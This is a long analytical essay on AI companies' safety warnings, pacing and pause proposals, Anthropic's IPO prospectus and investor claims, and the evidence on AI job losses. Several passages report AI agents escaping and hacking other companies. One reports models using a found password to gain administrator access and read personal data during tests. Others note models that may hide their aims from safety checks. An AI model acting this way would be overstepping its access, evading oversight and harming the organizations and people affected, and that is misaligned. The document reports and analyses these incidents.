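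The race argument does even less to excuse the job losses. If Anthropic closed, banks would buy agents from OpenAI, and their analysts would probably lose their jobs anyway. But the argument is supposed to show that taking part makes things better, and a junior analyst is no better off losing a job to a carefully built model than to a less careful one. A careful company may even speed up the losses, because employers hand work over sooner to AI they trust. Anthropic can still claim to help by publishing employment data or lobbying for better unemployment insurance. It could do much of that without selling the agents, though probably with less money and influence.

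### Pacing the frontier

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei proposed slowing down. He gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026): AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had worked together with fanatical devotion. He worries that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

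His plan has three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with governments' help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

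Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". For that reason, paddo says Amodei accepted Coxon's diagnosis and prescribed the opposite. That is a little unfair, because Coxon also wanted agreements between companies. In November Amodei went further and outlined a law that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

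Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Hubinger had already said that the company had no plan for aligning superintelligence, but it could lack a plan and still believe that one exists. Under Amodei's rule, Anthropic could therefore continue for years without knowing how to make its most powerful models safe.

Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself, and notes that Amodei, who proposes slowing the race, is leading it. If everyone slows down equally, the leader stays ahead. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Companies are unlikely to agree to slow down on any other terms, but these terms mean that Anthropic would give up much less under his plan than it would by stopping.

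In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) objects on technical grounds to schemes in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. He compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake at the edge. He adds that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to show that a model capable of great harm is safe, so auditors under commercial pressure may approve dangerous ones. Amodei's version of the scheme partly answers this, since his evaluators would also examine training and his proposed law would limit the speed of development, but it does not specify what a convincing argument for safety would look like.

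The plan contains nothing specific for workers either. Amodei lists "serious economic disruption" among the risks of AI, but all three steps concern how safely and how fast the companies develop it. Workers would have some more time to adjust if models improved more slowly, though existing models would keep spreading through offices.

### Conditional pauses

In October the writer Scott Alexander coined the name SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", to describe the demand that worried companies and employees stop regardless of what others do. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, would prefer a global pause. If the race continues, he wants the developers who take the danger seriously to build up a lead, halt just before superintelligence, and use all of that lead to make it safe, releasing their system just before less careful rivals catch up. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About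 AI Safety*, agrees that companies need a lead to take precautions. His post carries an advertisement for Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, though he says his views are independent of his sponsor.

The fallback depends on companies stopping after years of racing, when their models are most valuable and investors, and perhaps governments, are urging them to continue. It also requires the companies to recognize when to stop.

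Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, replies that Alexander attacked the weakest version of stopping. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that one company stop developing more capable models, move the staff to safety and products, and resume if nobody follows. This changes the earlier calculation because a company that resumes has lost only some of its lead. If a failed pause raises the risk from 18% to 18.5%, instead of to 20%, the pause is worth trying when the chance of a general halt is above about 4%, compared with 13% for a permanent exit. Irving admits that the company would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether others were following, and that companies rarely act on such evidence.

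Delaying AI would also mean deaths that it could have prevented. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within a decade. Roughly 60 million people die each year from all causes, while one percentage point of extinction risk is equivalent to about 80 million expected deaths. Even if AI would prevent every death, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced extinction risk by one point. These figures support the argument in Grace (2026), *Live disagreements with people around me*, that stopping AI too little would be far worse than stopping it too much. Grace also thinks a society that paused AI would probably start again.

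### Keeping models internal

The employees in Mills's report have debated whether to stop releasing the strongest models and use them only inside the companies. This would keep the models from terrorists and ordinary criminals unless someone stole them, but it would not protect anyone from a model that escapes. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post marking a year since the book came out, that OpenAI's agents began breaking loose in May and were hacking other companies by July, and that OpenAI disclosed this only at the end of July. The models responsible had not been released. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said that the company might slow down or hold back even when doing so was costly.

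A company could also use its hidden models to build better ones, which is the process Amodei most wants to slow. The public and legislators would know less about what AI could do, and a few companies would have abilities nobody else had.

Office workers might gain nothing under a version Mills describes, in which the companies keep the models to themselves but sell businesses products built on them. An insurer could then buy the finished claims work without having access to the model that did it.

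## What investors and customers are told

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before first selling shares to the public. Until then, its leaders had mostly described the dangers of AI in essays, interviews and posts, where exaggerating or understating them had few consequences. In September, the website The State of AI called existential risk "an unusually cheap thing" for Anthropic to discuss, and pointed out that its officers and directors would soon have to sign a document describing it. If the company believes its public warnings, it should tell investors much the same.

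### What risk factors are for

The "risk factors" section of a prospectus lists what could harm the business or its investors. Under American law, people who buy the shares can sue if the prospectus misstates something important or misleads them by omitting a fact. They can sue the company, the officers and directors who signed, and the banks that sold the shares, and they generally do not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. The regulator does not vouch for the contents, as the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) makes clear, so much of the pressure to be accurate comes from the threat of a lawsuit.

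Companies selling shares list nearly every risk because investors can sue them for leaving out one they knew about. Jay Ritter, an expert on share sales at the University of Florida, made this point in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Suppose someone buys an Anthropic share at $83 and it falls to $50 because an AI model causes an expensive accident. The buyer has a good claim to the lost $33 if Anthropic knew of the danger and left it out, but will probably lose in court if Anthropic described it. A loss of $33 on each of the 980 million shares in the eventual sale would total about $32 billion, while adding a paragraph of warnings takes a lawyer a few hours.

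A company is much less likely to get into trouble for exaggerating a danger than for understating it, since people it frightens away have no losses to sue over. So a risk factor is poor evidence that the company thinks the risk is likely. Statements about past events are better evidence because they can be plainly false. American courts have also let investors sue over risk factors that described something as merely possible when it had already happened.

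### The dangers in Anthropic's prospectus

The risk factors fill about 94 of the 335 pages of Anthropic's prospectus. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts them at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta and 50,400 for Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company. The length is weak evidence of unusual danger, because Quantinuum's risk factors are also long and nobody accuses that company of putting humanity at risk.

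The passage that made the news is about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the whole sentence, which is more guarded than the headlines. Anthropic writes that "concerns have been raised", inside and outside the company, that sufficiently advanced AI could pose such risks without appropriate safeguards. It adds that the risks are greatest if people misuse or weaponize the systems, or let them act with a high degree of autonomy. Read literally, this only reports that people have raised concerns, so it would be true even if Amodei thought the chance of extinction was one in a million. Hubinger's September post was much blunter, because it stated what people at Anthropic believe.

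In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz complains that the prospectus mentions existential risk "briefly only in the passive voice" and that Anthropic treats most alignment problems as prosaic. He thinks the company wants credit for a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business, and that it is "downplaying the danger quite a lot". Mills, by contrast, calls the document "an unusually candid warning". Both are right, because they are making different comparisons. Mills compares Anthropic with other companies that have sold shares, none of which in modern times has gone to such extremes, while Mowshowitz compares the prospectus with what Anthropic's own people say elsewhere.

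Anthropic is much more specific about smaller dangers. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning that its models write a growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research, "including our safety research". A misaligned model could therefore undermine the work meant to detect it. Anthropic also warns that its ability to measure alignment may decline as models get better at hiding their aims, and that a catastrophe might cost more than the insurance industry could cover. According to Mills, Anthropic tells investors that models' abilities may advance faster than its safety measures.

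Anthropic's prospectus also reports past incidents in which four of the company's models got into other organizations' real systems during security tests. In one case, the model used a password it had found to gain an administrator's access, then collected more passwords, changed settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic had disclosed the incidents before, but repeating them in a prospectus exposes it to lawsuits if the account is wrong. These disclosures are better evidence that the company takes loss of control seriously than the prospectus's sentence about humanity.

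Six weeks earlier, Semafor had published a satirical guess at the wording of the risk factors in *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), which is not a source for Anthropic's own wording.

The prospectus differs most from the public warnings in how it treats AI self-improvement, which was one of Amodei's reasons in September for wanting to slow the industry down. Mowshowitz reports that the business plan in the prospectus centers on "closing the loop", meaning that AI does more and more of the work of improving AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Amodei can answer that he only ever proposed limits that would bind everyone, and Mowshowitz finds the same condition in the prospectus. Still, investors read that success depends on self-improvement, which the public read about mainly as a danger.

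Anthropic's spending adds to the pressure to sell more AI. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts its commitments to buy computing at about $800 billion, roughly twelve years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Mills notes that some of the contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, while customers can cut their use fairly quickly. Outside shareholders will have little power to demand faster growth, because a special share gives the co-founders 50.1% of the vote on most matters. But Anthropic must still pay its suppliers, and it can do so only by selling much more AI.

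### Lost jobs as a cost to the company

In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026), Bhaskar Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, complains that the filing covers job displacement, catastrophe, rogue agents and the concentration of power only "as they might become a cost to Anthropic". Anthropic loses no money directly when a bank lays off a paralegal, but it would later if enough laid-off people voted to tax AI or limit its use.

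Chakravorti would like a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about the harm Anthropic's products could do to everyone else. He has helped to compile a register of 103 such risks, with examples such as a Polish doctor whose skills declined through reliance on an algorithm. Chakravorti says Anthropic mentions overreliance on AI once in the prospectus and never mentions the loss of workers' skills. That loss matters because, in the companies' optimistic account of office work, people supervise agents. If supervising makes people worse at the job, they will also get worse at noticing the agents' mistakes.

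A prospectus is for people deciding whether to buy shares, so the gap does not show that Anthropic hid anything. Chakravorti's better argument is that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against those of people "materially affected" by its conduct, and against its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Someone who loses their job to Claude is surely affected. But Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, lets only stockholders sue over that balance, and a displaced worker would need to own a large number of shares to do so.

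Chakravorti reports that Anthropic also warns investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". The company reasonably fears this, because if a model helped someone cause a disaster, the victims' lawyers would quote Amodei to show that the company had foreseen it. This counts somewhat against the theory that the warnings are only a sales pitch, since sales pitches don't usually create evidence for future plaintiffs. But the evidence is modest, because lawyers tend to include this sort of warning in lists of risks.

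Anthropic writes in the more optimistic part of the prospectus that AI will "rapidly transform every sector of the global economy", with more effect than electricity or the internet. Readers cannot tell from this ambitious claim how many people would still have jobs afterwards.

### A market measured in wages

In August 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic was preparing to tell investors that its total addressable market was worth more than $30 trillion. A total addressable market is the yearly revenue a company would have if it captured the whole market it claims to serve. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’*, explains that the estimate reportedly starts from all the work AI models could do, rather than what businesses spend on software. She notes that Anthropic and its peers argue that models can increasingly do office tasks,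 such as drafting a legal document or writing and reviewing code, "end-to-end".

The claimed market of $30 trillion is a quarter of world output, which is about $120 trillion a year. Earnings from work make up roughly half of that output, so the claimed market is also about half of what everyone on Earth earns by working. Fred Hickey, who writes an investment newsletter, called the claim "nonsense" and pointed out that the entire American economy produces $32.5 trillion a year.

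Other companies have made claims on this scale. Dina (2026), in *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more*, sets Anthropic's figure beside two of them. Uber's came from the value of every mile that people travel by private car or public transport, most of which they still travel without Uber. Vested Finance's *Anthropic claims a potential $30T market*, a post on a broker's blog, works out how much of each market the company's own revenue plan required:

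| Company | Claimed market per year | Planned revenue as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Uber (2019) | $6 trillion | 0.19% |
| SpaceX (2026) | $28.5 trillion | 0.07% |
| Anthropic (2026) | $30 trillion | 0.67% |

Anthropic's share corresponds to its reported goal of about $200 billion in annual sales by the end of the decade. Its claim is the least extravagant of the three on this measure, although the revenue figures are for different years. According to Vested Finance, a company would want so large a market because an investor who hears that sales must grow tenfold starts checking the assumptions, while one who hears that the company needs two-thirds of one percent of an enormous market tends not to.

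Measuring a market in wages can overstate what AI companies will earn. Suppose an insurer pays 1,000 claims handlers $60,000 a year each, and AI could do half of their work. By this measure, the insurer adds half of its wage bill, or $30 million, to the addressable market. But it would save nothing if it paid that much for the AI, so it will buy only at a lower price. If competition brings the price down to a tenth of the wages, AI companies will earn $3 million from the insurer. At the same ratio, the $30 trillion market would be worth $3 trillion, unless customers found much more for AI to do.

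The size of the market also does not determine what happens to the claims handlers:

| What the insurer does | Claims handled | Handlers employed |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts staff | as many as before | 500 |
| Grows a little | half as many again | 750 |
| Doubles its business | twice as many | 1,000 |

AI could replace $30 million of the original labour in every row. In his forecast about entry-level jobs, Amodei is predicting which row most employers will choose, and by when. An investor could therefore accept the $30 trillion figure without expecting unemployment to rise, or expect a large rise even while rejecting the figure.

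The revenue target is more informative. If Anthropic sold AI at the same price as human labour, $200 billion in sales would equal the work of about 3.3 million people on $60,000 a year. At a tenth of the price, the same revenue would require the work of 33 million. Some of that work would be extra, such as reports that nobody would have paid a person to write, so these figures are not forecasts of job losses. But meeting such a target by selling cheap office labour would change a great many jobs.

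Alex Brunicki, of the venture capital firm Backed VC, told Nolan that professional investors would treat the $30 trillion figure as something like a mission statement and build their own estimates from contracts and products. He thought small investors were more likely to take it at face value. That matters because Anthropic set aside up to 20% of its shares for small investors, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026).

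### What customers are told

The companies mostly tell customers that the same products will help workers. Microsoft calls its assistant Copilot and Anthropic calls its office agent Cowork, and both names imply that a person is still working. Microsoft has also told businesses that their employees will become "agent bosses" who direct AI agents. OpenAI boasts that heavy users of ChatGPT produce more economically valuable work, and the television commercials that Serazio studied also focus on people doing more. Suleyman's 18-month forecast for the automation of white-collar work conflicts with this message and with the name Copilot.

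AI companies have good commercial reasons to present their products as help for employees rather than as replacements. Employees can make a new system succeed or fail, and few will work hard to install one that they expect to replace them. The finance director, who may care more about the wage bill, can work out the savings without being told.

The legal terms also depend on people remaining involved. OpenAI's terms of use require customers to check the output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate. Anthropic's 2025 usage policy required a qualified professional to review Claude's advice in fields such as law, finance and insurance before it reached consumers. Such rules are sensible while models make mistakes, and they leave the customer responsible for catching those mistakes. They fit poorly with the idea of AI doing work from end to end, because a firm that has to check everything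 still needs people for part of the work.

The way an AI company charges affects whether it gains or loses money when its customers cut staff. If a customer pays for 1,000 Copilot users and dismisses 300 of them, Microsoft stands to lose 300 subscriptions. A company that charges by the amount of text its models process, as Anthropic does, can earn more when agents take over the dismissed workers' tasks. Microsoft therefore has a stronger financial reason than Anthropic to prefer that AI assist workers rather than replace them, although Microsoft also charges for some agents by use and Anthropic also sells subscriptions.

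AI companies change their emphasis with the audience. They tell investors about the labour that AI could replace, but describe it as a colleague to the employees who will have to use it. These accounts don't contradict each other. The insurer that doubles its business has 1,000 people working alongside AI, and the AI also does half of the old work.

### Job warnings and the share price

If investors value AI by the wages it could replace, a warning about lost jobs is also good news about the company's prospects. ION Analytics' *Anthropic’s white-collar doomsaying perfect pre-IPO theatre*, published soon after Amodei's January essay, makes this argument with figures. Anthropic was then aiming for 2027 revenue of $55 billion, which is almost 9% of the world's expected spending on AI software but only 0.7% of the $7.4 trillion market for professional services. In AI software, it would have to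 win that revenue from Microsoft and Google. The target looks much easier to reach in professional services, so a company about to sell shares would much rather be in that market. According to ION Analytics, it does not matter whether Claude can replace lawyers and bankers, as long as enough investors believe that it might, or believe that other investors do.

The markets reacted to such claims. ION Analytics describes a month of turmoil in early 2026, when investors feared that Anthropic's tools would let companies do without some of their suppliers. Software firms' shares fell first, and the worry then spread to firms that sell legal, financial and advisory work. These falls show that investors took the technology seriously, but they are poor evidence about employment, because a software company can lose half its value when its customers may switch to Claude, whether or not those customers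 employ fewer people.

The timing of Amodei's forecast is a problem for the theory as an account of his motives. He made the forecast in May 2025, a year and a half before the sale, and had softened it by the summer of 2026, when someone using it to promote the sale would have been strengthening it. A defender of the theory could reply that by August investors were getting the same message from the $30 trillion figure, with no mention of unemployment.

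Anthropic's business grew faster than the company had promised, which counts against the theory's implication that belief was running ahead of the business. Its revenue target for 2026 was $18 billion, and by Parekh's figures it took in about $33 billion in the first nine months. In February, investors valued the company at $380 billion, 27 times its yearly rate of revenue. At the November share sale they valued it at $1.5 trillion, about 22 times the rate in its third quarter, so the price had risen a little more slowly than sales. Most of the increase since February was therefore matched by sales to real customers. Fear may still have added to the price, because multiples usually fall as companies grow, and investors paying 22 times revenue are still betting on enormous growth.

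On 10 November, Anthropic (2026) announced an offering of 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Existing stockholders were to sell fewer than 3% of these, so nearly all the money would go to the company. Demand was strong enough to sell 980 million at $83, according to *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026). Will Hobbs, the chief investment officer at Brooks Macdonald, told Krudy that the price was "too rich for our tastes", partly because nobody knows how big the market is. The sale raised about $81 billion, beating the record of $75 billion that SpaceX set in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares closed at just over $97 on their first day, 19 November, even though American share indexes were at seven-month lows.

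All these buyers could have read that the company's technology might endanger humanity. Their purchases do not show that they disbelieved it, because extinction would make every other investment worthless too. A 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade would reduce the expected value of Anthropic's shares, government bonds, gold and houses by the same 10%, giving investors no reason to prefer one to another. Someone who fully agreed with Hubinger could therefore have bought the shares at $83. They would have had more reason to worry about the insurance, because a smaller disaster, in which survivors could sue, would hurt Anthropic's shares in particular.

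OpenAI has not yet had to submit a list of risks like Anthropic's. Parekh wrote in late October that OpenAI's share sale was "now expected next year". Its lawyers will be able to consult Anthropic's list when they write their own, and they will find it hard to justify leaving out a danger that the company's closest competitor has already described to the same regulator.

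## The job predictions compared with the labour market

Anyone can test Amodei's forecast of mass unemployment against the American government's monthly figures. In November 2026, the unemployment rate was 4.0%, slightly lower than when he made the forecast a year and a half earlier. The forecast runs until May 2030, so it is too early to call it wrong. But in May 2026 he and other executives began to sound more optimistic about jobs, and in July Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote that AI had caused no material rise in unemployment.

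### What would count as failure

Amodei said that within one to five years AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20%. The one-year mark passed in May 2026 with unemployment between 4.1% and 4.3%. Although he said "could", it is fair to treat the figures as what he expected. The unemployment prediction is easier to check than the jobs prediction because official statistics do not count entry-level white-collar jobs separately. However, a rise to 10% would confirm it only if AI were the cause, rather than, for example, a banking crisis.

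Suleyman made a more definite prediction. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative*, reports that he claimed in February that AI would have "fully automated" the tasks of white-collar workers, such as lawyers and accountants, in 12 to 18 months, or by August 2027 at the latest. McCrory predicted in July that AI would not noticeably raise unemployment over the following year.

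| Who | Claim | Window | It fails if | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 10–20% unemployment | May 2026 to May 2030 | AI has not pushed the rate to 10% | Open; the rate is 4.0% |
| Amodei | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs gone | May 2026 to May 2030 | Far fewer than half have gone | Open; some evidence of weaker hiring |
| Suleyman | White-collar tasks fully automated | February to August 2027 | People still do many of the tasks | Open, but unlikely |
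| Altman | Larger early losses of entry-level office jobs | No date | The losses do not appear | Wrong, by his own account |
| Huang | More jobs in total | About 2035 | Total employment has fallen | Open; employment is growing slowly |
| McCrory | No noticeable rise in unemployment due to AI | July 2027 | AI has clearly raised the rate | On course |

These forecasts concern different things. An employer can cut jobs by dismissing people or by not replacing those who leave. Suppose a bank has 100 junior analysts, and 20 of them quit or are promoted each year. If the bank halves its hiring from 20 to 10 a year, it will have 90 juniors after one year and 50 after five, without dismissing anyone. Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs would have come true at that bank, but the lost jobs would not appear in a count of layoffs. Some of the graduates it turned away would be unemployed, while others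 would have found different work or gone back to university.

Suleyman's claim is about tasks, so full employment does not refute it. AI could take over most of what accountants do today while firms employ as many accountants as before. The better test is how much of the work AI does. In a study Anthropic published in March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and McCrory found that people were using Claude for 33% of the tasks in computing and mathematical jobs, although a language model could in theory speed up 94% of them. Suleyman will almost certainly be wrong if he meant that firms would have handed over all of this work by August 2027, but the question is more open if he meant only that AI would be able to do it, because models are improving fast.

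### The official figures

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) put unemployment at 4.1% in October, within its narrow range since March. Professional and business services, which include law, accounting and consulting, had added 269,000 jobs since a low point in October 2025. That growth is evidence against a collapse of office work, although the category also covers temporary staff and waste collection. Unemployment among people with a degree was 2.6%, but this figure excludes everyone under 25, and so most of the new graduates Amodei was worried about.

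Hiring was weaker in November, when employers cut 6,000 jobs. Economists had expected a gain of about 90,000, and the government also took 78,000 off its earlier figures for September and October, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The loss of 6,000 means little by itself, because the survey cannot reliably distinguish a monthly change of less than about 122,000 from no change.

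Unemployment nevertheless fell to 4.0%, because people without work count as unemployed only if they are looking for it. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the labour force shrank by about 178,000 that month and by a million over the year. If all of those million people had stayed and failed to find work, the rate would have been about 4.6%, the same as a year earlier (Calculated Risk, 2025, *November Employment Report*). People leaving the labour force could therefore account for all of the year's improvement, though many of them may have retired. One economist quoted by Rainey called the November report "awesomely strong" because nearly everyone who wants a job has one. But hourly wages rose by 3% over the year while prices rose by 3.7%, which is unusual when employers are short of workers.

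None of this is close to what Amodei described. For unemployment to reach 10% by May 2030, about 10 million more Americans would have to be looking for work, assuming the labour force stays the same size. That is an average increase of roughly 240,000 a month from now on. It is possible, but it would take a shock on the scale of the 2007–2009 recession, when the rate doubled from 5% to 10%.

### Unemployment in the most exposed occupations

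National figures could hide losses in a few professions, so Massenkoff and McCrory looked at the occupations where AI does the most work. They used a government list of the tasks in about 800 occupations. A task counts as exposed if a language model could at least double the speed of the work and people often use Claude for it on the job. Use that automates the task counts fully, and use that only assists a person counts half. Computer programmers had the highest exposure, with 75% of their tasks covered, while 30% of workers, such as cooks and lifeguards, had no measurable exposure.

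Massenkoff and McCrory compared unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers with unemployment among those with no exposure, before and after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The gap between the groups had barely changed. They estimate that their method would detect an increase of about one percentage point. If every worker in the most exposed tenth lost their job, unemployment in the most exposed quarter would rise from 3% to 43% and the national rate from 4% to 13%, so the kind of upheaval that Amodei forecast would be obvious. But one percentage point of a quarter of the labour force is more than 400,000 people, so AI could have put a few hundred thousand people out of work without the study detecting it.

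McCrory returned to the subject in a post on X in July. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*, reports that newer data still showed no relative rise in unemployment among workers whose tasks Claude often automates. There were about as many job openings as unemployed people. McCrory thinks this is because AI remains "stubbornly jagged", very good at some tasks and poor at others. No occupation on the government's list had all of its tasks handled by Claude, and people with more expertise in a subject got better results from it.

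He also cited productivity figures. Output per hour grew by 2.0% a year from early 2022 to early 2026, compared with 1.6% before the pandemic, according to Peregian Digital Hub's *Why AI adoption hasn't yet moved the US labour market* (2026), a summary of the post. If firms had been producing as much as before with far fewer people, productivity would have risen much more.

The analysis has some weaknesses. Massenkoff and McCrory measure exposure mainly by what people do with Claude, which may differ from what they do with rival products. The Miami Herald notes that the unemployment rate McCrory cited, 4.2% for June, had fallen mostly because 507,000 people stopped looking for work. The comparison of occupations also leaves out graduates who have never had a job, since they have no previous occupation, and they are the people most likely to suffer if firms stop hiring. McCrory works for a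 company with a stake in the answer, but he had little to gain personally by publishing findings that his chief executive's critics would welcome.

### Young workers

The most worrying evidence comes from "Canaries in the Coal Mine?", a 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University. They used records from the payroll processor ADP to compare young workers in occupations more and less exposed to AI within the same firms. After ChatGPT came out, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by about 16%. Anthropic gives the study's results as a range of 6–16% and says the researchers attribute the fall mainly to slower hiring and less to dismissals.

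Massenkoff and McCrory found something similar in a different source, the government's household survey. Young people were 14% less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation than in 2022, while workers over 25 saw no such fall. The result was only just statistically significant, and some of the young people may have stayed in their old jobs or returned to education. Still, both sources show a similar pattern in the same group, which makes a fluke less likely.

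It is harder to show that AI is the cause. The Stanford researchers knew which occupations AI might affect, but not which firms had adopted it. Measures of exposure also disagree, with one ranking programmers above 99% of occupations and another above only 88%. Employers who hired too many people during the pandemic would have cut back on young programmers anyway, and higher interest rates hurt technology firms more than most. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn’t Happened* (2026) points out that hiring of teenagers for seasonal work also slowed, in parts of the economy that AI hardly touches. A general slowdown can explain why young people are struggling everywhere, but it does not so easily explain why they do worse in the exposed occupations within the same firm.

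Later evidence makes the effect look narrow. Stanford researchers found in a newer analysis of payroll records that American employment had grown by about 6% since late 2022, including in the most exposed occupations. GPA's *Researchers find no notable AI-related rise in unemployment*, a second-hand account, adds that the pay gap between more and less exposed jobs had hardly changed. But unemployment among new graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, and SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, thinks AI may be part of the reason. In a June survey cited by the Miami Herald, one in three employers reported using AI in place of entry-level hires, although the survey result does not show how many jobs each left unfilled.

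Even a 16% fall is a third of what Amodei forecast, and it applies only to the most exposed occupations, not to all entry-level office work. People who expect a larger fall can fairly reply that most of this one happened before AI agents were very useful.

### Firms that spend heavily on AI

A study of company spending seems to conflict with the predictions of job losses. In *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) matched payments to AI suppliers with employment records at 21,559 American firms. The payment data came from Ramp, which handles company cards and bills, and the employment data from Revelio Labs, which compiles it from online professional profiles. A firm counted as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row. The researchers estimate that over the two years after adoption, headcount at the heaviest spenders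 was on average 10.2% higher than it would otherwise have been, and entry-level headcount was 12% higher. Lighter spenders saw no significant change.

One objection is that growing firms buy more of everything, including AI. A start-up that has just raised money will probably hire people and subscribe to AI tools in the same few months. Heavy spenders were growing by about 9% a year before they adopted AI, compared with under 2% for firms that never did. Kharazian and colleagues therefore compare each adopter with firms that adopted later and went on to spend similar amounts per employee. The comparison works well for light spenders but less well for heavy ones, whose headcount already differed significantly from the comparison group's in 3 of the 11 months tested before adoption. Chance alone would produce a significant difference in about one month in twenty.

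The estimated effect also looks suspiciously large. It had reached 32% by 18 months after adoption, but the heavy spenders were paying only about $34 per employee per month at the start, and it is hard to believe that so little money made firms grow that much.

The heavy spenders were also small. The 1,664 firms averaged 27 employees, or about 44,000 people in all, while the 3,969 light spenders averaged 193, or about 770,000. The famous 10% therefore applies to firms with roughly one in twenty of the adopters' workers. At the light-spending firms, the entry-level share of staff fell by half a percentage point, a tiny change but in the direction Amodei would expect.

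The study is evidence against the idea that the firms keenest on AI are already getting rid of their junior staff. It cannot show that AI creates jobs overall, because growing firms may be taking customers from firms that are shrinking. Employment records also leave out some freelancers. In an earlier study of Ramp's payments, Stevens found that firms that had relied heavily on online freelancers later spent less on them and more on AI. For each dollar they cut from freelance work, they spent about three cents more on AI. If AI was doing the same work for three cents, those freelancers lost income that employee counts would miss.

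### Goldman Sachs's estimate and announced layoffs

In April 2026 Goldman Sachs economist Elsie Peng estimated that over the previous year AI had eliminated about 25,000 American jobs a month by replacing workers and added about 9,000 a month by making workers more productive, a net monthly loss of 16,000 (Fortune, 2026). By June the bank had lowered its estimate of the net loss to about 11,000 a month, according to *Gen Z is losing the most in the AI economy* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Peng scored occupations by how easily AI could replace workers and how much it could help them, then estimated how changes in employment varied with those scores. Goldman Sachs calls the result a "modest net drag".

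The figure of 16,000 jobs a month comes from a statistical model rather than a count of individual jobs, and it is far too small to see in the monthly employment survey. According to *AI is cutting 16,000 U.S. jobs a month*, an automated news summary, Goldman warned that its method probably overstates the net loss because it misses some of the hiring that AI has caused. The bank has separately credited data centre construction with about 200,000 jobs since 2022. Peng also found a widening pay gap between young and experienced workers in the occupations where AI can most easily replace people, which fits poorly with Stanford's finding that AI has hardly affected pay.

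McCrory and Peng do not necessarily disagree. At 16,000 jobs a month, AI would eliminate about 190,000 in a year, well below the 400,000 or so that Massenkoff and McCrory could have missed. Over five years, the same rate would eliminate just under a million jobs, or about 0.6% of the labour force. Losses would have to be about 15 times as fast to bring unemployment to 10% by May 2030.

Layoffs that employers blame on AI are easier to count but harder to interpret. Puresource News, a small news site, reports 136,000 over the three years before April 2026 and about 21,900 in that month. American employers dismiss well over a million people in an ordinary month. The stated reasons can also be unreliable. In 2025 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff that AI would shrink the workforce, but when the company later cut 16,000 jobs, it said the cuts had nothing to do with AI.

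Employers may like to blame AI because it sounds better than admitting that they hired too many people. Companies can also cut jobs to pay for AI, which leaves people unemployed but doesn't show that AI can do their work. *奥特曼认错、阿莫迪改口* (2026), from the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), cites the view of Andy Challenger, whose firm tracks American layoff announcements, that companies are mostly moving money from salaries to computing power. The article adds that about half of the companies that had cut customer-service jobs because of AI were planning to hire people again because the automated service was poor.

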